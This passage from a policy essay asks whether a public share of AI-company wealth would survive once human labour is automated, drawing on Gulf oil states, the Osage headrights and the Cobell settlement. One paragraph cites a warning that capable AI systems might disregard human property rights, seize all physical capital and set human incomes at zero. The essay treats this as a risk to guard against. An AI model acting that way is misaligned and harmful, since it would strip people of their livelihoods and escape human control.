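The more of the growth newcomers get, the sooner they would overtake the original owners. Suppose the economy doubles ten times and the original owners reinvest everything they earn. If newcomers receive 1 percent of the new wealth at each doubling, the original owners still have 95 percent of the total at the end. If newcomers receive half, which is closer to what the essay considers realistic, the original owners end up with about 6 percent, though that would still be worth nearly 60 times what they had at the start.

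The essay accepts that people would probably live much better during this transition, which could take decades or centuries, and that their political power might outlast their economic power. Its main warning is about losing control, and people could keep their income long after that. British aristocrats and gentry still own about 30 percent of England, by the writer Guy Shrubsole's estimate, although they stopped running the country long ago. It probably helped that the industrialists who replaced them also wanted strong property rights.

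### Why payments might continue anyway

Trammell and Ho suggest that today's support for old and disabled people could continue after AI replaces human labour if rich owners police one another. A rich person who evades tax faces a legal system that other taxpayers fund, partly because each of them would face legal trouble for not paying.

Suppose 100 owners of AI companies each pay the public $1 billion a year, and each makes $5 billion a year by trading with the others. An owner who stopped paying would save $1 billion but lose $5 billion if the others refused to trade, so no one would stop alone. But if all 100 agreed to stop, each would save $1 billion and trade would continue. Trammell and Ho accept that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end such an arrangement.

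Workers also have their own reasons to keep pensions going, since most expect to grow old and many have elderly parents. A ruling group that never expects to live on the public AI dividend has no such reason to keep paying it.

Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) and dispute the comparison with oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi defined a rentier state as one that lives mainly on income from abroad, which only a few of its people help to produce. A state that taxed privately owned AI would still need the owners to pay, and they could refuse or threaten to shut down production. Goldstein and Salib add that redistribution would help more people become owners.

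This argument works only if the owners control their machines in practice. A government with automated police could take over the data centres of owners who refused to pay. A public fund under government control is also much closer to a state oil company than to a private taxpayer.

Goldstein and Salib also draw on selectorate theory, which starts from how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader has $350 billion a year to spend. If the leader needs the support of half of 343 million Americans, that is only about $2,000 each, so public services that benefit everyone may be a better way to win them over. If the leader needs only 1,000 people who control the AI systems, the leader can give each of them $350 million.

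They conclude that a democracy would keep serving its majority even if one company owned all the AI, since voters could easily decide to take that company's profits. This is probably right as long as votes decide who governs. But the theory takes as given the number of supporters a leader needs, and automation might reduce that number. The theory also supports an equal dividend less than it supports public services, because a leader with a bare majority could pay only those supporters and give each of them twice as much as an equal dividend would.

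Goldstein and Salib doubt that the danger of revolt will disappear. Technology may strengthen the state, but it may also give ordinary people access to very destructive weapons, in which case rulers would have more to fear than they do now. This would be a terrible way to protect a dividend, because the weapons could kill huge numbers of citizens and rulers would have a strong pretext for watching everyone.

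Human rulers may also have to deal with AI systems that have their own goals. Growiec and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights, seize all physical capital and set people's incomes at whatever level it chose, possibly zero. Their policy analysis assumes that humanity avoids this.

One proposed safeguard is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and keep most of what they earn, so that they would lose something if courts and contracts stopped working. Supporters compare them to well-paid Americans, who give up roughly a fifth of their income to support old people they have never met. Most of these Americans pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse, though they might leave if the tax were 99 percent. Goldstein and Salib also want legal rights and duties for AI systems with their own goals, but they would restrict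 the systems' votes because anyone with enough computing power could otherwise create millions of loyal voters.

A legal stake might give AI systems good reasons to respect one another's property. It is less clear why they would have to respect humans' property too, since many societies have kept strict property law for some people while denying its protection to others.

### Whether large owners would protect small ones

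If citizens' shares have the same legal form as other shares, wealthy investors might defend them for fear of losing their own. How afraid the investors would need to be depends on what the ruler offers them.

At the Sanders bill's valuations, a 22 percent citizens' stake would be worth about $3.1 trillion, and private owners would hold the other $10.9 trillion. If the ruler cancels the citizens' shares and keeps the proceeds, private owners gain nothing and have strong reason to object. If the ruler gives the proceeds to private owners, they gain unless the cancellation raises the risk of losing their own shares by more than 28 percentage points. They might well believe a ruler who promised to cancel only the citizens' shares, especially if they had helped put that ruler in power.

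Governments have taken property from one group without frightening the rest into resistance. In December 1938 the German government ordered Jews to deposit their shares and bonds in special bank accounts, which made the securities easy to seize later. Most other Germans kept their property, and many bought Jewish businesses cheaply. Large owners don't always defend one another. When Russia arrested the oil billionaire Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003 and then broke up his company, Yukos, other billionaires mostly stayed quiet and kept their own companies.

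A government could cancel all Trump Accounts with a one-sentence law, because they have their own name and rules. If citizens instead held ordinary units in the funds that wealthy people use, their holdings would be harder to single out. But a ruler could still cancel every holding below $20,000, which would take nearly everything from most citizens and nothing from the rich. Citizens would be safer in a country with many medium-sized owners, since any cutoff would then hurt some people with money and influence. None of these protections would help if the ruler and the large owners were the same people.

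### What Gulf rulers still need from their citizens

The Gulf monarchies are the closest existing equivalent to states that live on income from machines. Most of their money comes from oil, foreigners do much of the work, and citizens still receive generous benefits. According to Noria Research, oil money in Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman has paid for citizens' education, health care, housing, jobs, and cheap food and energy. It has also allowed citizens to employ low-paid migrants, especially in their homes. Nationality and gender have determined who gets what, and women have often received their benefits indirectly.

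About 1.5 million of Kuwait's 4.5 million residents are citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Migrant workers are much more useful to the economy than many citizens, but get no share of the oil money. Work gives people little power if an employer can easily replace them and the state can deport them. People in countries without AI companies may be in an even weaker position. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that colonial powers needed the labour of the people they exploited, whereas an AI economy could exclude such people.

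Gulf rulers have shared money largely because they feared being overthrown. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog studied Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, when Marxist-led rebels in the southern region of Dhofar wanted to bring down the monarchy. The government responded with both military force and a rapid expansion of public services. They also compared countries around the world and found that such threats led to more welfare only in oil-rich states, and only when the rebels wanted to take over the central government.

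The same thing seems to have happened on a smaller scale in 2011, when protests spread through the Arab world. Saudi Arabia's king announced more than $100 billion in new spending. Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, officially to celebrate national anniversaries.

Rulers can need their citizens for other reasons too. While Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, leading Kuwaitis met the exiled ruling family in the Saudi city of Jeddah. Their support helped the family claim that it still represented the country, and the family promised to bring back the parliament it had suspended in 1986. Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in 1992. In May 2024, when the family no longer needed that kind of help, the emir suspended parliament again for up to four years.

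Governments can also win support without providing benefits. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), Gulf governments can win loyalty more cheaply by offering protection from danger, which gives them a reason to exaggerate or even invent threats. AI could make both easier.

Since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. It revoked the citizenship of 415 people in October 2026, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026), and of another 33 in December (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026). The government says these people obtained citizenship by fraud, but it is also trying to attract wealthy foreigners (Al-Monitor, *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues*, 2026).

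A ruler can therefore end people's benefits by revoking their citizenship, without changing the benefits themselves. This leaves more money for each remaining citizen. A law on AI shares should let people keep their shares if they lose their citizenship. Haidar's case also suggests that wealth alone doesn't protect people whose legal status depends on the ruler.

Equatorial Guinea has shared far less of its oil money than Oman has. In a passage that Drago and Laine quote, Eibl and Hertog say the state barely exists outside its security services and the president's small circle holds the money. President Teodoro Obiang relied for years on Moroccan soldiers as guards, so he needed the loyalty of local people less.

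Gulf rulers also hire many foreign soldiers and police, but they still depend on citizens as officers, officials and allies against rivals and larger neighbours. A ruler with an automated army would need such people less, and would be closer to Obiang's position. The comparison doesn't prove that such a ruler would share as little as Obiang, since the two countries differ in many ways and a few rulers may be generous. But the Gulf rulers' generosity is poor evidence that a regime with nothing to fear would keep making the payments.

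### The Osage oil shares

Native Americans' claims on oil and land are a different test, because they survived under a government that had very little need for the people who held them.

In 1906 Congress divided the Osage Nation's land in Oklahoma among the nation's members. The nation kept the oil and gas underneath as common property, which the federal government holds in trust. The Osage could insist on better terms than most tribes because they had bought their reservation with their own money. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received an equal share of the income from the oil and gas, called a headright. By 1925 a headright paid about $13,000 a year, several times what a typical American family earned.

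Congress never cancelled the headrights, but other people found ways to get the money. A 1921 law limited many Osage adults to $4,000 a year unless the government had certified them as competent. Local courts appointed guardians, usually white lawyers or businessmen, to manage their money. According to one government estimate, guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925.

Some people went further and killed Osage for their headrights, which outsiders could inherit. A rancher named William Hale arranged the murders of several relatives of his nephew's Osage wife, so that their headrights would pass to her and eventually to his family. The official count is about two dozen murders in the 1920s, but there were probably many more. Local officials did little, and some were involved. Osage leaders asked the federal government for help, and juries later convicted Hale and a few others. In 1925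 Congress prohibited people with no Native American ancestry from inheriting headrights from Osage whose ancestry was at least half Native American.

The headrights have lasted for 120 years. Congress set up the trust for 25 years, kept extending it, and made it permanent in 1978. Owners still receive payments every three months, although non-Osage people and institutions now hold roughly a quarter of the headrights. In 2011 the federal government agreed to pay $380 million, or about $170,000 per headright before legal costs, to settle a lawsuit over its mismanagement of the trust.

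This is encouraging evidence that a legal claim can survive even when its owners are weak, but there are two reasons not to rely on it. First, the government had little to gain from cancelling the headrights, which paid about $29 million in 1925, or around 1 percent of federal spending. Second, many of the people who robbed the Osage wanted the payments to continue. Guardians, merchants and murderers could get the money only if it reached the Osage first, and oil companies wanted secure leases. A ruler who controlled AI companies could keep the dividends without paying them to citizens first.

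### The trust accounts in the Cobell case

The federal government also managed money for several hundred thousand other Native Americans. From 1887 it divided many reservations into individual plots, held the land in trust and leased much of it to ranchers, loggers and oil companies. It was supposed to pay the income into an account for each owner. For more than a century it kept such poor records that it could not say how much it owed the owners.

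Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued the government on behalf of the account holders in 1996. A judge ruled in 1999 that the government had broken its duties as trustee. In 2008 a different judge awarded the account holders $455.6 million, about 1 percent of the $47 billion they had asked for, but an appeals court overturned the award.

The two sides settled for $3.4 billion in December 2009. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, and most of the rest was for buying small fractions of land and returning them to tribes. Congress approved the settlement a year later. The first payments, of $1,000 each, went out at the end of 2012, more than 16 years after the case began and the year after Cobell died.

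The government owed the money and also kept the only accounts, so owners could not show how much was missing. The main practical lesson is that citizens with AI shares should get statements from someone other than the government, and that companies should publish what they pay. Even courts with real authority took decades to deal with the theft and neglect in the Osage and Cobell cases.

These courts had authority because the rest of the country used them. Most Americans were workers, voters or property owners who wanted judges to enforce contracts and restrain the government. Small groups with little power could sometimes benefit from the courts' authority. If nearly all citizens lost their power at the same time, there might be no larger group with a reason to keep the courts working.

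### When the claim would hold

After full automation, nearly all of the cost of taking back the public's share would have to come from people other than ordinary citizens. That is possible, but only under fairly demanding conditions:

- Several independent groups control the AI systems and armed forces. None can rule without the others, and they rely on the same courts to settle their own disputes.
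- Citizens own the same kind of shares as these groups, in the same funds and registers, and no simple rule separates small holdings from those of influential people.
- People keep their shares even if they lose their citizenship, and they can check what they are owed without relying on the government.
- The AI systems that make payments and enforce the law refuse illegal orders, and no single group can retrain them.

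The conditions support one another. Identical shares do little to protect citizens if one group controls all the armed forces, and rival groups might agree to divide citizens' shares among themselves if those shares were easy to identify. Countries would also have to meet these conditions before automation was complete, while citizens could still insist on them. If one group controls the machines, the army and the courts, citizens will keep their income only if that group chooses to pay or someone outside its control can still force it to.
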